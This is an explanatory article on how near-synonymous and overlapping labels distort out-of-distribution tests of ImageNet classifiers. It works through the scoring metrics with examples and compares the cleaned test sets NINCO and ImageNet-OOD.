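# Near-synonymous labels as a source of error in out-of-distribution tests of large pretrained classifiers

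## What an out-of-distribution test measures

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test checks whether an image classifier can reject pictures of things outside the fixed set of labels it must choose from. The tester runs the classifier on images of in-distribution (ID) classes, which are in the label set, and OOD classes, which the test designer treats as outside it. A perfect system accepts every ID image and rejects every OOD image. Engineers run these tests because a classifier in use will eventually receive a picture of something it wasn't trained on. If it has no way to reject the picture, it will assign one of its known labels, often with high confidence.

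A tester who compares lists of label names will count a photograph labelled "African bush elephant" as OOD for a classifier whose label set contains "African elephant". If the classifier answers "African elephant" with high confidence, the tester records a failure to reject. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use this pair as an example in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, where they object that some benchmarks count images as OOD because of their labels, although the content is close to the ID data.

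The classifier's answer in that failure was true, because the bush elephant is one of the two living species of African elephant. The tester wanted to learn whether the system accepts unfamiliar things too readily, but learned only that the two lists of labels differ in their level of detail. A near-miss label is an OOD label so close in meaning or appearance to an ID label that the ID label is a correct or defensible answer. Near-misses are part of a larger contamination problem. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) reports test sets in which more than half of the images contain an object from an ID class.

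### ImageNet and WordNet

Most of the evidence comes from the ImageNet datasets. ImageNet-21K contains photographs sorted into roughly 21,000 classes. ImageNet-1K covers 1,000 of those classes and is the usual label set for large image classifiers. Its 50,000 validation images, which the classifier does not train on, usually serve as the in-distribution test set.

Both take their classes from WordNet, a lexical database of English that groups words for the same concept into synonym sets, or synsets. One ImageNet-1K class, for instance, is "horned viper, cerastes, sand viper, horned asp, Cerastes cornutus", five names for one snake. WordNet links each synset to broader terms (hypernyms), such as "frozen dessert" for "ice cream", and narrower ones (hyponyms), such as "pastry dough" for "dough".

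The ID label set itself contains near-synonyms, even before any OOD class is added. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), an audit of the animal classes in ImageNet-1K, notes that "sand viper" also appears in a second class, "hognose snake, puff adder, sand viper". It also lists "tusker", an elephant with long tusks, as conflicting with "African elephant", since most tuskers are African elephants.

Because the two datasets are nested, test designers can easily get OOD images by keeping the 1,000 classes as ID and drawing OOD classes from the other 20,000. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) did this in *Open-Set Recognition* with a processed version of ImageNet-21K. They summed each remaining class's semantic distance to all 1,000 ID classes, sorted the totals, and took 1,000 classes for an "Easy" split and 1,000 for a "Hard" one. The hard classes are closest in meaning to the ID classes, so they are a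 natural place to look for near-misses.

The usual rule for admitting an OOD class is that its samples should have no labels in common with the training data. This is the rule given in *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used toolkit and collection of OOD tests. If the rule is read as being about names, "dough" and "pastry dough" pass it, even though every picture of pastry dough is a picture of dough. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to each image. The depicted object must lie outside all 1,000 classes, and no object of any ID class may be visible anywhere in the picture.

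### A fixed list of answers

A classifier of this kind works in two stages. The network first turns the image into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that summarises what is in it. A final layer then turns the features into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_1000)]

Here z_k is the logit for class k. The 1,000 probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, and there is no 1,001st output for "something else". ImageNet-1K has no "viola" class, unlike ImageNet-21K, but it does have "violin". An ImageNet-1K classifier shown a viola must still assign all the probability to its 1,000 classes, most likely to "violin".

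Large-scale pretraining complicates what an out-of-distribution test measures, because a model may have learned to recognise classes that its final label set lacks. Pretraining is a first round of learning on a bigger or broader collection, before the model acquires its final label set. The eight supervised classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested differ in how they were pretrained. ResNet50, an older network, learned from ImageNet-1K labels alone. Three others, including a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, learned the ImageNet-21K labels first and were then trained further on ImageNet-1K. DINOv3-7B learned from well over a billion images without any class labels, after which the researchers froze it and trained only a final layer on ImageNet-1K. A model pretrained in either of these last two ways may have learned to recognise violas, even though its final layer has a label for violins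 and none for violas.

What a model learns about things outside its label set depends on what its training requires. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped heavily, because nothing in the training task had required it to tell them apart. Broader pretraining teaches a model some of the missing distinctions, and Rozumnyi and colleagues take it as known that a larger pretraining corpus improves OOD detection. Li and colleagues are not convinced that scale solves the problem, because the final classifier still learns only to sort images among its own classes, not to judge whether an image belongs to any of them.

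If a network accepts a viola as a violin, the test result doesn't show why. The network's features may not distinguish the two instruments, or they may distinguish them while the final layer and the rejection rule don't use the difference.

### Scores and thresholds

The OOD detector is the part of the system that rejects images. It is usually a formula added after training that leaves the classifier unchanged. The detector computes a score s(x) for an image x. If s(x) is at least a threshold τ, it accepts the image as ID, and otherwise it rejects the image as OOD.

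The simplest common score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest of the classifier's 1,000 probabilities. If the photograph of the bush elephant yields 0.91 for "African elephant", 0.05 for "tusker" and 0.04 for everything else, its MSP is 0.91, and a detector with a threshold of 0.6 accepts it. The same detector rejects a picture whose top class gets only 0.3. Other scores use the classifier's features. The Mahalanobis score, for example, measures how far an image's feature vector lies from the nearest class average in the training data, after correcting for how much the features normally vary.

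Li and colleagues argue that neither kind of score measures whether an image belongs to an ID class. MSP measures how much the classifier splits its probability between known labels, and feature distance measures how unusual the image's features are. An image can be hard to label and still belong to an ID class, or belong to a new class and still have features typical of an ID class. Near-synonyms in the label set illustrate the first case. An ordinary photograph of a long-tusked African elephant might yield 0.48 for "African elephant" and 0.45 for "tusker", both of which are correct. The MSP is 0.48, so with the threshold at 0.6 the detector rejects an ID image because the label set has two names for what the picture shows.

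*Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) reports that many of the highest-scoring false accepts on the ImageNet tests in OpenOOD can be explained by overlap between the ID and OOD classes, or by fine-grained ambiguity of meaning, rather than by overconfidence. In one example, the detector accepted an image with the OOD label "black olives" as "pizza", an ID class. The image shows a pizza with olives on it.

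### FPR95 and AUROC

Two numbers summarise how well a detector separates ID from OOD images. One is FPR95, the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Lower is better. An invented example with 20 ID and 10 OOD images shows the arithmetic.

| Pile | MSP scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| 20 ID images | 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74, 0.68, 0.61, 0.42 |
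| 10 OOD images | 0.91, 0.87, 0.72, 0.64, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.33, 0.27, 0.19 |

Ninety-five per cent of 20 is 19, so the threshold is the 19th-highest ID score, 0.61. Four of the ten OOD images score at least that much (0.91, 0.87, 0.72 and 0.64), so FPR95 is 40%. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an FPR95 of about 95%. On the Fi-ImageNet-1k images, the best pairing of a supervised classifier with a detector that Rozumnyi and colleagues found had an FPR95 of 64.4%.

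AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The OOD image at 0.91 scores higher than nine ID images, the one at 0.87 scores higher than seven, and the next four score higher than three, two, one and one. So 23 pairs are in the wrong order and 177 are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 177/200 = 88.5%. In the experiment with dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

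Suppose the two highest-scoring OOD images are bush elephants, both of which the classifier called "African elephant". Without them, FPR95 falls to 2/8, or 25%, and AUROC rises to 95.6%, even though the detector is the same. Near-misses affect both metrics disproportionately because a good classifier gives them high scores, and high-scoring OOD images worsen both metrics.

Near-synonyms can also raise FPR95 by lowering the scores of ID images, which lowers the threshold. Suppose the ID image at 0.61 had been the long-tusked elephant, and its score had dropped to 0.45 because "tusker" took half the probability. The threshold that accepts 19 of 20 ID images would fall to 0.45, two more OOD images would be accepted, and FPR95 would rise from 40% to 60%. In a real test with tens of thousands of ID images, no single image could affect the threshold this much, but a whole class whose probability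 is split between near-synonyms could still lower it.

### Two kinds of shift

Test images can differ from training images in two ways. In semantic shift, the classes change, as when the test set contains violas and the training set had none. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the images look different, as when the training set has photographs of African elephants and the test set has pencil sketches of them. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as the case where the training and test sets share no labels, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), while the probability of each label given the image, P(y|x), stays the same.

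The tests described so far are meant to measure semantic shift, but detectors also respond to changes in an image's appearance that leave its class the same. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, an ID class, and the classifier still labeled it correctly with 98% confidence. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, had scored the original photograph higher than 99% of the OOD images in their test set, but it scored the zoomed version higher than only 61.6% of them. In another test, they used sketches of ID classes as the ID images and ordinary photographs of new classes as the OOD images. All nine detectors they tried fell below 50% AUROC, so the photographs tended to score as more familiar than the sketches.

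OOD images from an outside source may differ from the ID images in style, framing or resolution, and a detector can score well by responding to those differences instead of the new class. Drawing the OOD images from ImageNet-21K keeps the style constant, since the same process collected both sets. But the remaining ImageNet-21K classes include broader terms, narrower terms and close neighbours of the ID classes, so this choice carries a greater risk of near-miss labels.

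### New classes or wrong answers

There is also disagreement about what rejection is for. In new-class detection, the detector should flag images of classes that were absent from training, perhaps so that someone can collect more of them and extend the label set. In failure detection, it should reject any image the classifier would get wrong, whatever the reason. The correct decision for an image can therefore depend on the aim.

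| Image | Classifier's answer | New-class detection | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an African elephant | African elephant | accept | accept |
| Sketch of an African elephant | umbrella | accept | reject |
| Denison barb, an aquarium fish outside the label set | electric ray | reject | reject |
| Photograph labelled "African bush elephant" | African elephant | reject, going by the label | accept |

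The choice between testing new-class detection and failure detection can change which detector performs better. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared MSP with Max-Logit, which uses the largest logit as its score, and averaged the results over 13 networks. Max-Logit had a slightly higher AUROC for new-class detection on their test set (80.5% against 79.8%), but MSP had a higher one for failure detection (86.9% against 84.1%). The two scores ranked the OOD images almost identically. The difference came from misclassified ID images, which Max-Logit scored higher. This helps if the aim is to accept every known class but hurts if the aim is to catch mistakes.

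This disagreement affects how near-miss labels should be scored. Someone building a finer catalogue of elephants might well want a bush elephant rejected, since the existing label set doesn't separate it from the forest elephant. For someone who wants to keep wrong answers out of a system's output, "African elephant" is fine and rejecting it would be a mistake. "Violin" is strictly wrong for a viola, so both aims call for rejection, but Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky consider the two instruments practically indistinguishable unless one can compare their sizes side by side, which a single photograph seldom allows.

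Failure-detection tests should accept "African elephant" as a correct answer for an image of a bush elephant, but they often count it as an error. They check the classifier's answers on ID images against the labels, whereas they treat every answer on an OOD image as incorrect by definition, because no ID label can match an OOD one. To score such an answer properly, someone has to compare it with the image.

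## How near-miss labels enter a test set

That comparison can have several results. "Lorikeet" is true of a rainbow lorikeet, "violin" is false of a viola but hard to fault from a photograph, and "sea lion" is wrong for an elephant seal. A test designer who looks only at the names sees three pairs of different words, and can't tell from them which OOD class is a fair test and which will cause good answers to be counted as errors.

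| Relation | OOD label | ID label | The ID answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym, or nearly | organ pipe | organ | correct |
| Sub-type | rainbow lorikeet | lorikeet | correct |
| Broader term | frozen dessert | ice cream | correct for some images |
| Overlap missing from WordNet | police dog | German shepherd | correct for most images |
| Look-alike | viola | violin | wrong but defensible |
| Always pictured together | aqualung | scuba diver | correct for the picture, not for the labelled object |
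| Sibling | northern elephant seal | sea lion | wrong |

"Organ pipe" is nearly a synonym for "organ". A pipe is only one part of an organ, but a photograph of organ pipes is also a photograph of an organ, and *In or Out?* treats the two classes as the same. Sub-types are a clearer case, since every rainbow lorikeet is a lorikeet and all pastry dough is dough. Other OOD test sets contain the bobwhite quail and the king vulture, although "quail" and "vulture" are ID classes.

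When a test label is broader than the classifier's prediction, the label alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. For example, "ice cream" is correct for images labeled "frozen dessert" that show ice cream, but wrong for those that show sorbet.

WordNet records links for both of those relations, which a test designer could follow, but it has no link between classes that overlap because they come from different ways of classifying. "German shepherd" names a breed and "police dog" names a job, so neither is above the other in WordNet's hierarchy, yet most pictures in the "police dog" class show German shepherds. The "alley cat" class overlaps with ImageNet-1K's cat classes in the same way. Yang and colleagues, who built the ImageNet-OOD test set, give the example of "herbivore" and the ID class "cattle". They attribute the missing links to WordNet sorting living things partly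 by biological rank and partly by everyday category.

Some pairs of labels, such as "viola" and "violin" or "basin" and "lakeside", have distinct meanings but are hard to tell apart in photographs. A basin is technically outside the label set, but Yang and colleagues found many pictures in the "basin" and "lakeside" classes so alike that either label would fit. The people who labelled ImageNet had the same difficulty as the classifier, and the dataset's creators acknowledged that visual ambiguity between classes can lead to labelling errors. Some pictures labelled "viola" may therefore show violins, in which case the OOD label is wrong and the classifier is correct to answer "violin".

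An aqualung is the breathing apparatus that a scuba diver wears. Nearly all the images in both classes show a diver wearing one, so "scuba diver" describes them correctly even though the OOD label names the equipment. The two labels are far apart in WordNet because one names a person and the other a device, so a search for neighbouring terms would miss the pair.

The northern elephant seal, unlike the lorikeets, is a fair OOD class. It and the sea lion are both seals in the everyday sense, and a classifier might easily confuse them, but sea lions have external ears and elephant seals don't, so a test designer can count "sea lion" as an error. The tyrannosaurs in ImageNet-O, an OOD test set of images that fooled a classifier, are also a fair class, though the nearest ID class is "triceratops". Sibling classes like these make a test hard, and a designer who removed every OOD class that resembled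 an ID class would lose them along with the lorikeets.

### When the image is at fault

A photograph of a table knife often also shows a plate, and "plate" is an ID class. A photograph of the sky may include an airplane. *In or Out?* calls these cases incidental contamination. The OOD class is valid, but some of its images also contain an object from an ID class. In categorical contamination, the OOD class itself coincides with an ID class or falls inside one.

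Sometimes the ID object is the labeled subject of the image rather than part of the background. In Textures, a collection of images sorted by the pattern they show, many of the "striped" images show zebras, so "striped" and "zebra" are both correct labels for the same part of the picture.

Even a careful comparison of class names will not find these images, so someone has to look at each picture. The aqualung is near the border between the two kinds of contamination, but in practice it counts as categorical because almost all pictures of aqualungs also show divers. Deleting those pictures would leave very few images in the class, whereas a designer could delete the pictures of knives with plates and still have a class of knives.

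### The Sumatran orangutan

All of these verdicts depend on agreement about what the ID class covers. That agreement can fail, as with the ImageNet-1K class for orangutans, whose synset, "orangutan, orang, orangutang, Pongo pygmaeus", contains three everyday names and one Latin one. Suppose a test designer adds photographs of the Sumatran orangutan as an OOD class, and the classifier labels them "orangutan".

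The answer is correct by the everyday names, since a Sumatran orangutan is an orangutan. It is wrong by the Latin name, *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers to the Bornean orangutan. The Sumatran orangutan is a separate species, so by that name it would be a sibling class and a legitimate test. WordNet also gives each synset a gloss, a short definition. The answer is correct by this synset's gloss, which describes an ape of Borneo and Sumatra.

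The training images are a fourth possible authority, and the one that shaped the classifier. ImageNet's builders searched the web for variations of each keyword, and people then checked the pictures against the synset's definition. A search for "orangutan" would probably have returned both species, and a checker using that gloss would have had no reason to reject the Sumatran ones. If so, the classifier was trained on the same species that the test presents as unfamiliar.

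*In or Out?* excludes an image from the OOD test set if it fits even one keyword of any ID class. The Sumatran orangutan is therefore removed, while the northern elephant seal stays because no ID keyword covers it. This cautious rule avoids counting it as an error when a detector reasonably treats an image as ID. Someone who needed to tell the two orangutans apart could reasonably define the class by its Latin name instead, but they would also have to check the training images and remove any Sumatran orangutans from the ID class.

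### Checking that the names differ

Near-misses were already a problem in much smaller datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain images 32 pixels on a side, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Researchers often train a classifier on one and use the other as the OOD set. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (Shalev, Adi and Keshet, 2018) points out that the two datasets share classes such as "truck". When CIFAR-100 is the ID set, 10% of the OOD images are therefore trucks, a class the classifier was trained on. When CIFAR-10 is the ID set, the share is 1%.

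The 10% is best read as an upper limit for this one pair of labels, because the CIFAR-100 class is actually "pickup truck". A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is correct, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it labels any picture of a pickup "truck". But "pickup truck" is a correct answer from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 only for those CIFAR-10 trucks that are pickups, and CIFAR-10's creators meant their "truck" class to contain only big trucks.

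In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 and examined the CIFAR-10 images that its detector rated most similar to the training data. The highest-ranked images were labelling mistakes, a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". Automobiles and trucks that resembled the buses and streetcars of CIFAR-100 ranked next. Many of the "automobile" pictures were vans, which also appear in the CIFAR-100 class "bus", and "truck" and "pickup truck" contained similar vehicles, whatever the datasets' creators had intended. The low resolution makes these pairs harder to separate. When the researchers, who knew the class names, sorted the two collections by eye, they reached an AUROC of about 96%.

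Shalev and colleagues had cited the shared classes to explain why their detector beat three others in every comparison but two. Both exceptions used CIFAR-100 as the ID set. The OOD images came from CIFAR-10 in one and from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, in the other. Their model labelled 56% of the LSUN bedrooms "bed", a defensible label, and 26% of the LSUN bridges "bridge", the correct one. But the competing detectors were tested on the same images, so overlap would explain the lost ranking only if it hurt this detector more than the others, for instance because it recognised the shared objects better.

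Test designers who moved to ImageNet-1K were more careful about names. For *MOS* (2021), Huang and Li hand-picked 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, and 50 categories from Places, a collection of scenes. They chose classes and categories that were "not present in ImageNet-1k" and sampled about 10,000 images from each group. The supplement lists every category so that others can reuse the selection, and many researchers have done so.

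*In or Out?* reports finding ID objects in 2.5% of the plant images and 59.5% of the Places images in the samples inspected. The Places categories included "hayfield", "cornfield" and "lagoon", although ImageNet-1K has classes for hay, corn, seashores and lakeshores. Most "underwater" pictures showed ID objects such as coral reefs and scuba divers, and most "ocean" pictures showed ID objects such as seashores. The plant images probably contained fewer ID objects because ImageNet-1K has few classes for wild plants, so a species like *Coprosma lucida* had little to overlap with.

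Huang and Li used all 47 patterns in the Textures collection. Four of the pattern names are adjectives that correspond to ID classes: "bubbly" to "bubble", "honeycombed" to "honeycomb", "cobwebbed" to "spider web" and "spiralled" to "spiral". A check for identical names would miss all four overlaps.

These selections are still in use. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tests detectors on the same Places subset and on the full Textures collection. It describes the Places subset as filtered to eliminate semantic overlap with the ID categories, and Textures as disjoint from the ID objects, although the inspection two years earlier had found overlap in both.

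Another approach was to compare names against a longer list. The Species dataset was meant to provide OOD images even for models trained on all of ImageNet-21K. It contains over 700,000 iNaturalist photographs of 1,316 species that had no class in ImageNet-21K, sorted into ten large groups. A species missing from the list of 21,000 classes must also be missing from the 1,000, but it can still belong to a broader class that is on the list. The largest of the ten groups is fungi, most of which fall under the ID class "mushroom". Yang and colleagues found a second case in the species "Agaric xanthodermus", which belongs to the ID class "agaric". Checking against 21,000 names instead of 1,000 doesn't prevent these errors, because the check covers only the species itself and not the broader classes that contain it.

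### ImageNet-21K minus ImageNet-1K

Researchers usually build an out-of-distribution test set for ImageNet by deleting the 1,000 in-distribution (ID) classes from ImageNet-21K and sampling from the rest. Papers call the remaining classes "disjoint" because no class appears on both lists, but an image from a remaining class can still show something that an ID label also describes.

Both collections contain classes from several levels of WordNet. No class in ImageNet-1K is an ancestor of another, so the 1,000 include no pairs like "dessert" and "ice cream". But a class among the 1,000 can be an ancestor or descendant of one among the other 20,000. When a designer deletes "lorikeet", the class "rainbow lorikeet" remains with all its photographs, as does "frozen dessert" when the designer deletes "ice cream".

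The label "organ pipe" entered a test set through a variant of this process. The organisers of the annual ImageNet competition changed its class list between 2010 and 2012, and a later test set, 360OpenSetClasses, consists of the 360 classes that are on the 2010 list but not the 2012 one. "Organ pipe" is one of them, but the 2012 list includes "organ", so a classifier trained on that list has already been trained on images of organs.

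Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem either. The 50,000 images in ImageNet-1K-OOD come from 1,000 classes chosen at random from ImageNet-21K after excluding the ID classes, and *In or Out?* found the bobwhite quail and the king vulture among them. C-OOD, another benchmark built from ImageNet-21K, filters its classes but still includes the "basin" class and "orange, orange tree", even though "orange" is an ID class.

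### Choosing classes by WordNet distance

The "Easy" and "Hard" splits from *Open-Set Recognition*, with 50,000 images each, belong to the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which uses the structure of WordNet and not just its list of names. Vaze and colleagues ranked each candidate class c by its summed distance to the ID classes, where the distance d(c, k) between two classes is the number of steps along the tree from one to the other:

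D(c) = d(c, 1) + d(c, 2) + … + d(c, 1000)

A sum of this kind measures how close a class is to the ID set as a whole. It is a poor guide to whether one particular ID class already covers it. If WordNet is treated as a simple tree, the arithmetic for a sub-type is easy. "Rainbow lorikeet" hangs directly below "lorikeet", so every path from it to another ID class goes up one step to "lorikeet" and continues from there. Each of the 1,000 distances is therefore one step longer than the distance from "lorikeet" itself:

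D(rainbow lorikeet) = D(lorikeet) + 1000

On average, the rainbow lorikeet is one step further from the ID classes than the lorikeet is. If the lorikeet's average distance were 14 steps (an invented figure), the rainbow lorikeet's would be 15, the same as that of a truly new class that happened to average 15. Only the single step to "lorikeet" shows that the rainbow lorikeet is a sub-type of an ID class, and that distance has little effect on an average that includes 999 others.

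A near-miss can therefore land in either split. A sub-type of an ID class will have a small sum and look hard if that class has many relatives in the label set, and a large sum and look easy if it has few, though the ID answer is equally correct in both cases. Consistent with this, the inspection in *In or Out?* found ID objects in 41.6% of the sampled images from the Hard split and 53.4% of those from the Easy split. Those figures include incidental contamination, so they don't isolate the effect of the sum, but they show that a large total distance hasn't kept ID objects out.

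The benchmark also has three smaller parts, one each from datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft variants. Their design avoids much of this problem. Vaze and colleagues trained on some classes of each dataset and held back the rest as OOD. For the birds, they used 100 species as ID classes and 100 as OOD classes. Annotators had marked every bird image for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and the researchers averaged these marks to get a profile for each species. They then graded each OOD species as easy, medium or hard by how closely its profile matched that of an ID species. Because all the labels are species, no label can be a broader term or a sub-type of another. The hard group still contains look-alikes by design, but the difference between two species is defined independently of WordNet.

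The assumption that disjoint classes mean new content has persisted for the ImageNet part of the benchmark. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) uses the benchmark to isolate semantic shift. But a rainbow lorikeet involves no semantic shift, because the label set already contains its class.

### Keeping the images that fool a classifier

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-O to make OOD tests harder (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). Earlier tests for ImageNet classifiers had used textures, scenes or synthetic blobs, which a detector could reject with little ability to recognise objects. The researchers wanted images in the style of ImageNet that a classifier would confidently get wrong. They used 200 of the ImageNet-1K classes as the ID classes. To find OOD images, they took the full ImageNet collection, deleted all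 the ImageNet-1K classes, ran a ResNet-50 on the remaining images and kept those it assigned to an ID class with high confidence. Graduate students then selected 2,000 clear, high-quality images by hand. The students had memorised the ID classes so that they could spot pictures showing more than one.

The filter keeps candidate images that the classifier labels with high confidence. Some may be OOD images that it gets badly wrong, which is the failure the designers wanted to find. Others may show an ID object that it has correctly recognised. The filter should raise the share of these overlapping images, since a decent classifier is confident more often when it is right. Suppose that 5% of the candidates show an ID class, and that the classifier is highly confident on 60% of those and on 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, the filter would keep 300 overlapping images and 475 OOD ones,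 raising the overlapping share from 5% to about 39%.

The percentages in that example are invented, and the conclusion is an inference from how the filter works, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure. But some overlaps certainly got through both the filter and the students. ImageNet-O includes "pastry dough", "analytical balance" and "pickle", and *In or Out?* matches the last two to the ID classes "scale" and "cucumber".

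Some evidence points the other way. In the samples that *In or Out?* inspected, 20.2% of the ImageNet-O images contained an ID object, against 32.1% for ImageNet-1K-OOD, whose makers had drawn its classes at random. If the filter did concentrate overlaps, the students seem to have removed many of them. The ResNet-50 may also have been confidently wrong often enough for the effect to be small. Counting the overlaps just before and just after the filter, but before the hand selection, would show whether the filter concentrated them.

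## Removing ambiguous classes and images

The most direct remedy is to leave doubtful classes and images out of the test. Removing a class such as "organ pipe" loses little, but someone has to find such classes among thousands, and a rule broad enough to catch them all will also catch some fair ones. In 2023 two teams built cleaned test sets for ImageNet-1K. *In or Out?* introduced NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a dataset assembled one class at a time. Yang and colleagues instead made ImageNet-OOD by cutting down ImageNet-21K.

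### NINCO: looking at every image

Each NINCO class began as a base class, meaning all the images filed under one name in an existing collection or newly gathered from the web. Of the 64 classes, 35 came from the Species dataset, seven from a collection of food photographs, and one from ImageNet-21K. Most of the others came from sets of scenes and indoor objects, or from websites such as Flickr. NINCO's makers picked classes that looked varied and difficult. They couldn't sample at random because nobody has a list of all the concepts a classifier might meet.

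They then checked each base class against the ID labels, using the one-keyword rule that excluded the Sumatran orangutan. They settled some cases with WordNet's glosses and others with iNaturalist's taxonomy and Wikipedia.

They then looked at every photograph in the remaining classes. Few people can remember 1,000 class names, so next to each image they displayed the five ID classes that a vision transformer rated most likely. They removed the image if any ID object was even partly visible, or if they couldn't decide whether one was there. They also removed images that didn't show the OOD object, since iNaturalist's users often photograph an animal's tracks or remains. They generally trusted iNaturalist's species labels, because experts had curated them.

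The five suggestions help most with ID objects that the model has recognised, which are the ones that would cause a correct answer to count as an error today. They help less with objects the model missed, which a better model may later recognise and be marked wrong for, so the inspectors still had to search each picture themselves. The finished dataset has 5,879 images, about 92 per class.

### ImageNet-OOD: cutting down ImageNet-21K

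Yang and colleagues wanted OOD images collected the same way as the ID images, so they used only a processed version of ImageNet-21K. They first removed the 1,000 ID classes and all their broader and narrower terms, such as "frozen dessert" and "rainbow lorikeet". Then they removed everything under "organism" in WordNet, because WordNet is missing some links, such as the one between "herbivore" and "cattle".

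That left 5,074 candidates. Checking each against every ID class would have meant 5,074,000 comparisons, so the researchers kept only sibling classes, which share a direct parent with an ID class. "Microwave", for example, has the parent "kitchen appliance", and its siblings include the food processor, the ice maker and the hot plate. This left 2,874 candidates and 13,831 pairs. For each pair, the researchers looked at example images of both classes and admitted the candidate if they could tell the two apart. They stopped once they had admitted 1,000 classes. The hand selection took 20 hours, or about five seconds per pair. At that speed, the full set of comparisons would have taken more than 7,000 hours.

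The shortcut assumes that classes from distant parts of WordNet don't look alike, which is false for "aqualung" and "scuba diver". "Aqualung" passed this stage, probably as a sibling of some other breathing device, because nobody had to compare it with "scuba diver".

The next filter deals with classifiers that learn a coarser distinction than their labels suggest. Suppose the only two ID classes are "dog" and "vehicle". The classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and then it isn't clear that a cat is new to it. Yang and colleagues therefore widened each ID class to its broadest ancestor in the hierarchy that contains no other ID class. In this example "dog" becomes "animal", so the cat no longer counts as OOD. "Microwave" can't be widened, because "toaster" is also an ID class under "kitchen appliance". The food processor therefore stays in the test set.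 On this reading, the filter in practice removes candidates whose parent category contains only one ID class.

Finally, the researchers reviewed the 1,000 candidate images whose features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K's validation images. They deleted individual images and whole classes, including the aqualung, that they couldn't distinguish from ID ones. This review took six hours. The finished ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes, about 50 per class, and took 26 hours of work.

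The procedure is much better at finding bad classes than bad images. Six hours for 31,807 images is less than a second per image, so an ID object in the background of an otherwise suitable image had a good chance of being missed.

### A puffin, a viola and a donut

The two sets of rules can give different verdicts on the same candidate.

| Candidate | Under NINCO's rules | Under ImageNet-OOD's rules |
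|---|---|---|
| Puffin | class admitted, many images dropped | removed with all other organisms |
| Viola | nearly all images dropped as doubtful | removed in the hand selection |
| Donut | admitted | absent from the final list |

No ImageNet-1K keyword covers the puffin, so NINCO's rules admit it as a class. The image check would reject many puffin photographs, because puffins nest on sea cliffs and both "cliff" and "seashore" are ImageNet-1K classes. A usable photograph would have to show the bird against the sky or in close-up. ImageNet-OOD's rules exclude both the puffin and the rainbow lorikeet without anyone looking at a picture, although only the lorikeet belongs to an existing ImageNet-1K class.

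The viola fails under both NINCO's and ImageNet-OOD's rules. Its name might pass NINCO's keyword test, though "fiddle" is another name for the violin class and some dictionaries apply that word to the whole violin family. Its photographs would still fail, since an inspector has to drop any image in which the instrument might be a violin. Including a violin for size comparison wouldn't help, because the image would then be excluded for containing a violin. Under ImageNet-OOD's rules, the viola is a sibling of "violin", so it reaches the hand selection, but it fails there because the people selecting images can't tell whether it is a violin either.

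NINCO includes the donut, which is one of the classes that detectors most often accept as in-distribution (ID), usually as "bagel". A person can tell a donut from a bagel, so an OOD test should catch this mistake. ImageNet-OOD's published class list has no donut, most likely because of the sibling shortcut. WordNet puts donuts under "friedcake" and bagels under "bun, roll", so a donut has no ID sibling and never becomes a candidate. If so, the class is missing because of its position in WordNet, not because it is ambiguous.

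ImageNet-OOD does keep other close neighbours. Its list includes limes and grapefruit, for example, while ImageNet-1K has lemons and oranges.

### Why the newer detectors lost their lead

Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet-1K. They used their own OOD set and OpenImage-O, which contains 17,632 photographs that human labellers picked from OpenImages. The table gives each detector's average AUROC in per cent and its difference from MSP, the simple baseline.

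| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Max-Logit | 87.9 (+3.3) | 80.5 (+0.7) |
| Energy | 87.6 (+3.0) | 79.9 (+0.1) |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 (+1.2) | 80.7 (+0.9) |
| ViM | 88.9 (+4.3) | 79.8 (0.0) |
| ASH-B | 90.1 (+5.5) | 79.5 (−0.3) |
| ReAct | 82.7 (−1.9) | 63.4 (−16.4) |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 (−8.6) | 64.8 (−15.0) |
| KNN | 76.0 (−8.6) | 59.3 (−20.5) |

ASH-B, which prunes and rescales the network's features before scoring, beats MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O. On ImageNet-OOD, it does slightly worse than MSP, and no detector beats MSP by as much as one point.

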